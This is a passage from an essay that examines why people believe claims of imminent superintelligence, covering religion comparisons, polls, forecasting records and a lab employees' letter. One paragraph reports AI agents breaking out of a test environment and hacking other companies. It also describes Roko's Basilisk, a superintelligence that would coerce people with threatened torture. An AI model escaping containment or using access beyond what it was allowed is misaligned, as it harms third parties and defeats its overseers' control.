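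It is also unclear how many people share the outlook. In a survey that Geraci publicised through robotics websites, 30% of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, though they may not have believed what they read. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

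### A longer history of technological salvation

Other historians place Moravec and Kurzweil in a long tradition of mixing religious hope with technical ambition. Geraci cites David Noble, who traced this mixture back to medieval Europe and called it the "religion of technology". Riccardo Campa (2018), in *Il culto della singolarità*, places the singularity among repeated Western attempts to found a new universal religion compatible with science. John Bozeman wrote in 1997 about "technological millenarianism" in the United States.

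Millenarianism is the belief that a total, collective transformation of the world is coming. The word describes what most singularity believers have in common better than "religion" does, since it doesn't require a god, a church or even a hope of living for ever. It depends on the size of the change someone expects, whatever their reasons for expecting it, so it can apply to revolutionary Marxists and also to an astronomer who has calculated that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth next year.

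Geraci thinks the belief that people will become immortal and godlike is "transparently religious", whether believers credit God or the laws of nature. That conclusion seems hasty, because it matters how the promise is supposed to come true and what reasons there are to believe it. People used to pray for protection from smallpox, but that didn't make vaccination religious. Geraci says he neither supports nor rejects the new promises of immortality.

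### Do believers rely on faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, who helped devise the Lovelace Test, made a more direct accusation in 2012 with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. They called believers in the singularity fideists, meaning people who believe on faith and not because of evidence or argument. In outline, their case is this:

1. The singularity resembles the miracles of Christian creeds in that it would be very important, nobody has observed it, and it is remote in time.
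2. A rational person who believes in such an event needs either a proof from secure premises or strong evidence from experience.
3. There is no such proof. Chalmers's argument, for example, starts from the premise that there will be human-level AI. This isn't certain, because human minds might be more powerful than any Turing machine, in which case ordinary computers could never match them.
4. The evidence from experience isn't good enough either.
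5. Believers are therefore fideists, whatever the future holds.

The last clause means that they would still be fideists if the singularity arrived tomorrow. That is fair, since a belief held without good evidence can still turn out to be true.

Vinge replied that pure proof is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for new technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. One sign he suggested was a machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". He conceded that some people in the field may rely somewhat on faith rather than reason, but he didn't mind. He thought that without a little faith, entrepreneurs would fail less often, but the world would lose or postpone many inventions.

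Vinge is right that a forecast doesn't need certain premises. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% hasn't proved that it will rain, but she isn't relying on faith either. A reader in the forum thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* also objected that it is odd for Bringsjord and his colleagues to try to debunk the arguments of people who supposedly believe without any. They could answer that people sometimes give weak arguments for a belief they would hold anyway.

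The accusation therefore applies to people who are much surer than the evidence allows. The 2026 measurements are consistent with both slowing and accelerating progress, so they don't justify certainty that an intelligence explosion will happen or that it won't.

### Roko's Basilisk

In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. It goes roughly like this:

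1. A future superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible would want to exist early, so that it could help more people.
2. It would therefore want people in its past to work as hard as they could on building it.
3. The threat of punishment might make them work harder, so it would torture anyone who had known that it might exist and had not helped.
4. Anyone who reads this now knows, and had better start helping.

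The post caused an uproar. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes it in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of what people now call Roko's Basilisk and said it had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler compares the Basilisk with older religious arguments. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God, because a believer gives up little and a mistaken unbeliever could lose everything. The Basilisk has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, since a different superintelligence might punish everyone who had helped its rival, just as a different god might punish Pascal's believers. Also, once the machine existed, torturing people could not change how hard they had worked to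 build it. The machine would have a reason to carry out the threat only under an unusual theory of rational choice, in which it matters that people could predict what the machine would do.

Singler sees the expectation of a superintelligence with aims of its own as an example of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that resemble religious ones. She notes that the community's members wanted to perfect human rationality and treated religion as its opposite, yet were upset by something very like a threat of hell. Epstein goes further and treats the Basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than an actual AI church, but he gives no evidence that it has members. Some readers were clearly frightened, but a moderator can remove a post about a thought experiment, and people can discuss it, without believing it.

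### The "TESCREAL" bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) treat belief in the singularity as part of a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading mind through the universe), Rationalism (the LessWrong kind), Effective Altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future).

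*Whose Safety?* (2026) accepts their account and summarises its claim that the bundle continues the eugenics tradition, partly through its ideas about IQ. It also summarises the claim that the bundle, like Christianity, depends on a choice between utopia and apocalypse. The paper adds that fear of apocalypse hasn't stopped members of the bundle from building AGI but drives them to build it first.

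Critics of the label object that it lumps together people who disagree. It would cover both Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, for example, despite their different ideas of the singularity. An effective altruist who donates mosquito nets may have no opinion about superintelligence. The seven groups' overlapping membership and shared history are worth studying, but they don't show that everyone in the groups holds the same beliefs. People also talked about nuclear power in terms of utopia and apocalypse, so that contrast isn't unique to religion.

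Horgan's accusation that the singularity is a cult has a similar problem. He laughed at the singularity when he debated Kurzweil in 2008, but now finds it frightening because some of the world's richest men take it seriously and the American government listens to them. That may be a good reason to worry about them, but it isn't evidence that they worship anything. A billionaire could use talk of the singularity to get what he wants without believing in it.

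### An AI church and a search for prayers on Reddit

Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church for AI called Way of the Future and registered it with the American tax authorities. According to Epstein, its stated focus was "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski said in 2017 that this god would not cause lightning or hurricanes, but asked what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, over $172,000, to a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he said that he was restarting it and that a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

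Way of the Future is a religion by function, at least if its members do what its founder says. It is a borderline case by content, because its god would be a machine. Mormon transhumanism qualifies more easily, since its followers already belong to a religious tradition. Lincoln Cannon, its leading theologian, told Epstein of the singularity and the resurrection of the dead, "In my mind they're the same thing." But Cannon's beliefs are evidence only about Mormon transhumanists, and most people who expect a singularity are neither Mormons nor members of Way of the Future.

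To find out how ordinary people talk about AI, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, studied posts on Reddit. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose six forums, including ones about the singularity, transhumanism and Christianity.
2. They searched for phrases under four headings: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies, and prayer or ritual. The phrases included "worship AI", "digital immortality" and "I talk to ChatGPT every day".
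3. They collected the highest-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each, which gave them 2,051 texts.
4. A small language model extracted the "religious or spiritual points" from these texts, 7,857 in all.
5. A program repeatedly merged similar statements and had the model write a summary of each group. This left 29 clusters, which the researchers labelled with parts of a religion, such as miracles, prophets and rituals.

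Cheres and colleagues found users who hoped that AI would defeat death, compared the singularity to the Rapture (the taking up of believers into heaven), or consulted ChatGPT like an oracle. They conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI, and say that the religious framing "arose organically" from the discussions.

It can't have done so entirely, because the study searched for religious phrases and then told a model to extract religious points. It shows that such talk exists, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require a random sample of posts about AI, and preferably a comparison with another subject, such as football or diets.

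Some of their evidence is not very religious. One user joked about being polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me". In the Christian forum, people who wondered whether AI would produce the Antichrist were applying a religion they already had. Cheres and colleagues also compare a prompt to a prayer, but typing a question and getting an answer is more like asking a librarian. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for advice may never have heard of the singularity.

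### Mechanisms, disasters and changes of mind

Defenders of singularity forecasts reply that the forecasts describe how the event would happen. In an interview with Richard Marshall in *time will tell*, Vinge separates the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers can investigate each route and may find that it doesn't work. They can also try to measure the feedback that an intelligence explosion would need, whereas no comparable measurement would be evidence for or against the Second Coming.

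This defence works less well for Kurzweil, who presents accelerating progress as a law of evolution. A process that is bound to succeed whatever the obstacles starts to resemble providence. Hugo de Garis, another writer Geraci discusses, even suggests that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable.

Singularity forecasts can also fail, as Vinge's will have if superhuman intelligence hasn't come by 2030. But preachers have also given dates for the end of the world, and those dates have passed. It is more useful to compare what people in each group do after a forecast fails. Anyone who says only that the singularity will come "one day" has made a forecast that can't fail.

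Many people who take the singularity seriously expect it to be a catastrophe. According to Popular Science, Vinge warned in a 1993 essay that soon after the arrival of superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". Lawrence thinks this fits the religious pattern, and writes in *Future of AI 5* that the day of judgment can lead to heaven or hell. He has a point, since Revelation is also full of destruction. But people's fates there depend on whose side they are on, whereas an AI that wiped out humanity would kill those who had warned about it along with everyone else.

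A bigger difference is whether people can change the outcome. In the ancient apocalypses, God has already decided what will happen. Chalmers thought that people might choose to prevent a singularity. The researchers who warned in September 2026 of an intelligence explosion wanted governments to act, so they presumably didn't think the outcome was fixed.

Defenders also point out that singularity forecasters disagree and change their minds. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. This proves little by itself, because religions have always had schisms and reforms. Revisions based on evidence are more telling. Cunningham and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but still concluded that the feedback had probably been too weak so far, which people who needed to believe in an explosion would not have been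 keen to publish.

The comparison with religion suits some texts and groups much better than others. It suits Kurzweil's awakening universe, Levandowski's church, and a Facebook group called Singularity 2045, which asked members to send out messages about the singularity at 20:45 on the first day of each month to help bring it about by 2045. It doesn't suit Good's argument or an economist's model of AI research, which involve neither salvation nor devotion. Many people fall in between. For example, an engineer might accept the economist's model because of the data and also hope that the singularity will let her see her dead father again.

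## Why do claims of imminent superintelligence attract belief?

An engineer who hopes the singularity will bring back her father has an obvious motive for believing in it, but most people who expect superintelligence probably have no such hope. It is surprisingly hard to find out how many people expect superintelligence, and how soon.

### What people tell pollsters

In a survey of 2,000 American adults, 67% thought companies would develop superintelligence and 23% thought something would prevent them. The survey used the term "superhuman AI" but gave the usual definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about AI risk, published the results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

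Although respondents had just read that many AI researchers thought AI might go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks, few expected it to happen that quickly. So belief in an intelligence explosion seems to be a minority view, even among people who expect superintelligence.

The pollsters also tested what people knew about current AI. Of those who scored highest, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of those who scored lowest. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 59% expected it.

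Few polls ask how soon people expect AI to match or surpass human intelligence. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how likely AI was to "eventually" become more intelligent than people, and someone can think that very likely without expecting it in their lifetime. Public First's *What does the public …* reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and that 44% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence.

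Polls about danger depend heavily on the wording:

- In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that month, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
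- Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* cites a survey in which 53% considered this outcome somewhat or very likely.

Someone who puts the risk at 5% could, without contradiction, be concerned about it, call it moderate and deny that it is likely. These questions also don't separate superintelligence from other dangers.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Two beliefs therefore need explaining: much of the public expects superintelligence some day, and a much smaller group, including many people who build AI, thinks it may be only a few years away.

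### Progress that people can see

People may believe these claims because they have noticed how fast AI is improving. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll conducted in March, a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Staff at AI companies see more of this progress than anyone else because they use unreleased models.

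Some forecasters change their predictions in response to events. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows individuals rather than averages, which can change simply because different people are answering. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers who forecast AI progress, pushed back their predicted dates for AGI during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026.

But visible progress can't explain why Good and Vinge expected superhuman machines decades ago, when computers could do very little, or why LeCun and Amodei disagree about where LLMs are heading when they have seen much the same public results. Public First's figure fell only from 56% to 55% in a year, so that year's new models hardly changed public opinion.

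### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists who study expectations examine the effects of promises about new technology, whether or not the promises are true. Such promises attract investors and ambitious graduates, whose money and work produce results that make the promises more credible. Rivals then join in for fear of being left behind. Moore's law worked partly in this way, because chipmakers planned their products to keep up with it.

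Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises a *Noema* magazine essay arguing that superintelligence looks inevitable because of particular choices about funding, attention and legitimacy, and that different choices would lead to a different future. The essay concludes that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief, not whether AGI is coming.

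The point about funding is a good one. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, and anyone who extrapolates the resulting trend is also assuming that the spending will continue. But it is still worth asking whether AGI is coming, because no amount of money can produce something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. If the spending does produce a superintelligence, the promise will have been true, even if it helped bring about that result.

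This explanation also does not explain why investors chose to believe this promise rather than another. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual worlds, but the public showed little interest in living in them.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Companies that sell AI have an interest in making it sound powerful. Many critics think this explains even their warnings that AI could kill everyone. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the accusation before rejecting them all:

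- **Hype.** If AI is clever enough to wipe out humanity, it must be clever enough to do your office work.
- **Distraction.** Newspapers that are writing about extinction have less space for plagiarism and water use.
- **Regulatory capture.** If AI is very dangerous, governments may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.*, Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for predicting the American housing crash, thinks an AI slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese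 and open-source competitors. The article notes that this is only an allegation, and that Anthropic has been warning of catastrophe for years.

The financial stakes are large. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, mentions "many soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" among the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Self-interest may also influence how people define their goals. *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology.

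Alexander replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also says that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Those early warnings are good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell a product, but commercial interest may still affect how often they mention it now. The survey result is about whether AI might be catastrophic, which someone can believe without thinking that superintelligence is close.

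Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives a different reply, that the warnings are terrible marketing because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. Seymour's article points out that the warnings haven't hurt business so far. Both could be right, since a warning might raise both the profits investors hope for and the chance that a government will step in. The results don't show what anyone intended, though, because marketing can backfire.

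### Testing the interest explanation on a letter

Employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. It is a useful test because its signers could lose a lot of money if AI development slowed down. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the text. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

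akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatures on the first day, and thezvi soon counted 1,224. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

Some facts about the letter fit sincere worry better than promotion. On the first day, 267 of the signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, so they could gain no fame from signing. The letter also doesn't mention extinction, which a company using fear to promote itself would presumably put first. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained about this omission, saying that opening a sentence with "To realize AI's potential" makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care, when in his view it could wipe out humanity.

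Critics can point out that signing required little, because the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies in the lead, as Burry says. The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China among the objections. It also mentions the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

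The last complaint overlooks the problem the letter describes. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, it loses customers to the other, so each keeps racing whatever the other does. Even a sincere company could then reasonably ask for an outside referee. Still, a company that feared disaster might accept losing some customers to avoid causing it.

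That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its own model training. The pause suggests serious concern, but OpenAI also had a security failure to fix, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes about superintelligence.

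The signers were a small minority of employees at their companies. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, compared the number of signatures with employee counts on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Many of the others may have agreed without signing, or not yet heard of the letter. The signers also disagreed with each other. One OpenAI employee wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while another looked forward to a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and opposed stopping.

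The letter is strong evidence that some people inside the companies believe the warnings. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the companies profit from them, because a company can profit from warnings that its employees believe.

### Close communities and the news

People who expect superintelligence soon often know each other and have read the same things. A Lawfare review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker traces their outlook to Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil, who had created a loosely shared vision of what AI might do long before ChatGPT was released. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes company insiders who spend their nights and weekends with other AI obsessives, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

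If five friends tell you that AGI is three years away, but they all got the idea from the same essay, you have heard something closer to one opinion than five. A group can also give more status to members who take its central idea seriously. At OpenAI, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever used to lead colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!", and an employee who thought AGI was a century away would have found it awkward to join in.

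People also choose which groups to join. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, who in 2023 put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. They expected AGI sooner than another group of very good forecasters did, and had studied AI much more closely, but they were also interested in AI to begin with. Their earlier forecast could therefore reflect either their knowledge or their interest.

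This explanation works best for company staff and members of online forums. The public doesn't socialize with these groups but does hear about their opinions. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a September 2026 poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises news coverage for treating AI industry insiders as experts. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that this was "not unreasonable", she replied "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists believe people in the industry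 too readily, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

She is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on the fate of humanity. But people who build it know relevant things, such as how quickly the newest models are improving, so journalists have some reason to ask them.

### Living at the decisive moment

If superintelligence is a few years away, people alive now will decide what happens to everyone who comes after them, which makes an ordinary job in software feel very important. The political scientist Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that excitement about AGI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious".

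The evidence for this motive is mostly anecdotal, and it is hard to see why imminent superintelligence would appeal to people who expect only harm from it. Most generations that thought they were living at the turning point of history were wrong, which is a reason for caution. But the physicists who built the first atomic bomb correctly thought their work would change the world.

### Fluent machines

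People tend to assume that anything that talks fluently has a mind. Some people treated even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, as if it were listening to them. Someone who feels that ChatGPT understands her may find it easy to believe that a later version will understand everything.

Polls show that many people rate AI's thinking highly. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 48% of adults under 45 said AI was at least as good as humans at reasoning and thinking, compared with 31% of older adults. But such answers also depend on what people think of the humans being compared with AI. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, respondents rated AI smarter than humans in general by a margin of 4 percentage points, smarter than Democrats by 13 and smarter than Republicans by 15, largely because people have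 a low opinion of the other party's intelligence.

Bryson Gillette's survey gives some reason to doubt that people believe in imminent superintelligence mainly because they attribute minds to machines. Its test included a question on whether AI can experience genuine emotions, and the people who scored highest overall were the most likely to expect superhuman AI. Good and Vinge also could not have been misled by fluent machines, because they made their predictions before such machines existed.

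### Is AGI a conspiracy theory?

Heaven (2025) combines several of these explanations in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*. He argues that belief in AGI resembles belief in a conspiracy theory because it involves magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence. He also thinks the belief benefits powerful companies and draws money away from more tangible problems.

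The comparison works best for people who move the date back after each failed prediction without losing confidence. It works less well for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have moved their dates both earlier and later. But moving a date doesn't prove that someone would ever give up the belief, so it would help if forecasters said in advance what would change their minds.

A conspiracy theory is normally a claim that a group of people is secretly causing something. AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The claim that executives only pretend to fear AI in order to raise share prices is closer to a conspiracy theory. It could still be true, since companies do sometimes conspire, but anyone who makes it needs evidence of what executives privately think.

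### Why sceptics might want to be sceptical

Sceptics can have motives too. In 1950 Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines can't think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suspected that it was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. Mind Matters, a website that welcomed Heaven's article, suggested that "fame and fortune" lie in telling terrifying stories about AI. It belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, and its writers may well want human minds to be special. That motive explains Landgrebe and Smith's scepticism less well, because they also deny that engineers will ever match a crow's intelligence.

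Skeptics can also have a financial interest in their position. LeCun has founded a company to develop the kind of AI that he recommends instead of LLMs. Burry's fund disclosed bets against Nvidia and another AI company in 2025, which gave him a financial reason to call the industry overvalued. A novelist who says that no machine will ever write a good novel has a livelihood to protect.

People can find it as hard to give up a reputation as to give up money. Marcus has criticised neural networks for decades, and it would be painful for him if they led to AGI, which might help explain why he saw Astra as a vindication. But he soon admitted that Astra might manage a task or two from his bet, which someone who cared only about his reputation would have been slow to do. Industry employees who speak out can also benefit from being critics. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals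 and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that these don't invalidate their warnings.

Believers in imminent superintelligence have far more money on their side than sceptics do. That matters for judging the industry as a whole, but much less for judging one person, who may care more about being right in public than about the value of any shares they own.

### Does explaining a belief discredit it?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot compares warnings about AI with ancient prophecies of the end of the world. Thelot says the similarities indicate that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This comes close to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A warning can be correct even if it resembles an old myth. For example, towns still need flood defences even though stories about floods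 are thousands of years old.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and an expert then warns you about it. If she would give this warning 90% of the time when a system is dangerous and 30% of the time when it isn't, her warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. The odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. If her employer would make her give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the system is dangerous, you learn nothing from it and your estimate stays at 10%.

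Learning that her warning is worthless doesn't justify going below 10%, though, because it removes a reason to believe the warning without providing a reason to think it false. The warning would count against the danger only if she were more likely to give it when there was no danger. The same applies to a sceptic who would have dismissed the danger whatever the evidence.

Whether readers can check a claim themselves also matters. They can check whether AGI requires a copy of the brain, so Landgrebe and Smith's motives are irrelevant to their argument. But they have to take Anthropic's word for how much of its AI research Claude leads, and Anthropic's interest in the answer is a good reason for someone outside the company to examine its records.

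## Whose predictions have held up?

Both sides have been making predictions since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The comparison is uneven because a forecast of human-level AI by 1985 failed once that year passed without it, while a claim that machines will never do something stays open until a machine does it.

### Chess, Go and the box in the pen

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, and Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research, were the best-known early optimists. The doubters included the philosopher and machine translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the chess master David Levy, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, and Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

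| Who | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell (1958) | Within ten years a computer will be world chess champion and will prove an important new theorem | Missed; Deep Blue beat the chess champion in 1997 |
| Simon (1965) | Within twenty years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Wrong |
| Minsky (1967) | Within a generation the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Wrong |
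| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999 and 2005) | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and the singularity will come in 2045 | Open |
| Bar-Hillel (1960) | "No existing or imaginable program" could tell what "pen" means in a story where a child finds his toy box in the pen | Wrong; LLMs routinely handle such sentences |
| Levy (1968) | No program will beat him in a chess match within ten years | Right |
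| Hofstadter (1979) | Programs that can beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players" | Wrong in 1997 |
| Hut (1997) | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 |

Some of these people said less than others remember. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he insisted that he had never said it. People often shorten Hofstadter's answer about chess to "no", but he thought that a program good enough to beat everyone would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry.

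In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He was describing the programs of the time, but he has a reputation for having said that computers would never play good chess. When a program from MIT beat him in 1967, AI researchers celebrated as if it had refuted him. He also argued that strong players see what matters in a position without counting through the moves, and he doubted that counting could replace this. He was wrong about that, since Deep Blue won largely by counting through moves. He was right that the optimists of the 1960s would miss the dates they had predicted.

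Kurzweil's first deadline, 2029, is close. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him as calling that date one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". GPT-4.5 has already passed a five-minute version of the Turing test, but the terms Kurzweil agreed to in a 2002 bet require judges to interview each candidate for two hours.

The most accurate early forecast may have come from a poll of experts on when computers would show adult human intelligence, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. MIRI notes that the most common answer was "More than 50 years" and thinks these experts did pretty well.

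### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested two common suspicions about such dates. They used 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had gathered from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of these predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The first suspicion was that forecasters always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, soon enough to seem important but too far off to embarrass them if they are wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34, or about a third, put it 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Predictions do cluster in this range, though most fall outside it.

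The second suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, was that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions. They rejected the law because only 12 of these put AI within five years of that date. But someone who hopes to be saved by AI should be happy with any date before her death, so their test doesn't show whether people favour dates within their own lifetimes.

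Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, comes from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they thought a spreadsheet column showed whether an expert had made each prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original claim.

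Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Human-level AI was predicted to be 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI agents to reach an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but agents reached it in April. Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 32% by the end of 2026, but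 the best score reached 94% in September. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel that supplied many of these forecasts, has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. In 2025, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result. Two months later, Alpöge announced his Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

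Other tests give a different result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had overestimated that year's benchmark scores. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, also overestimated benchmark scores but greatly underestimated revenue. Epoch AI adds that people can expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmarks measure it badly, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Their AGI predictions could therefore be right even if all their score predictions were wrong. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

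Company leaders erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five forecasts by September. One came true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were:

- Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
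- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The website tracks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often the industry is right. Some of the failed predictions were near misses. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, though that is only one company. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicts something in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen.

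### AI 2027, graded by its authors

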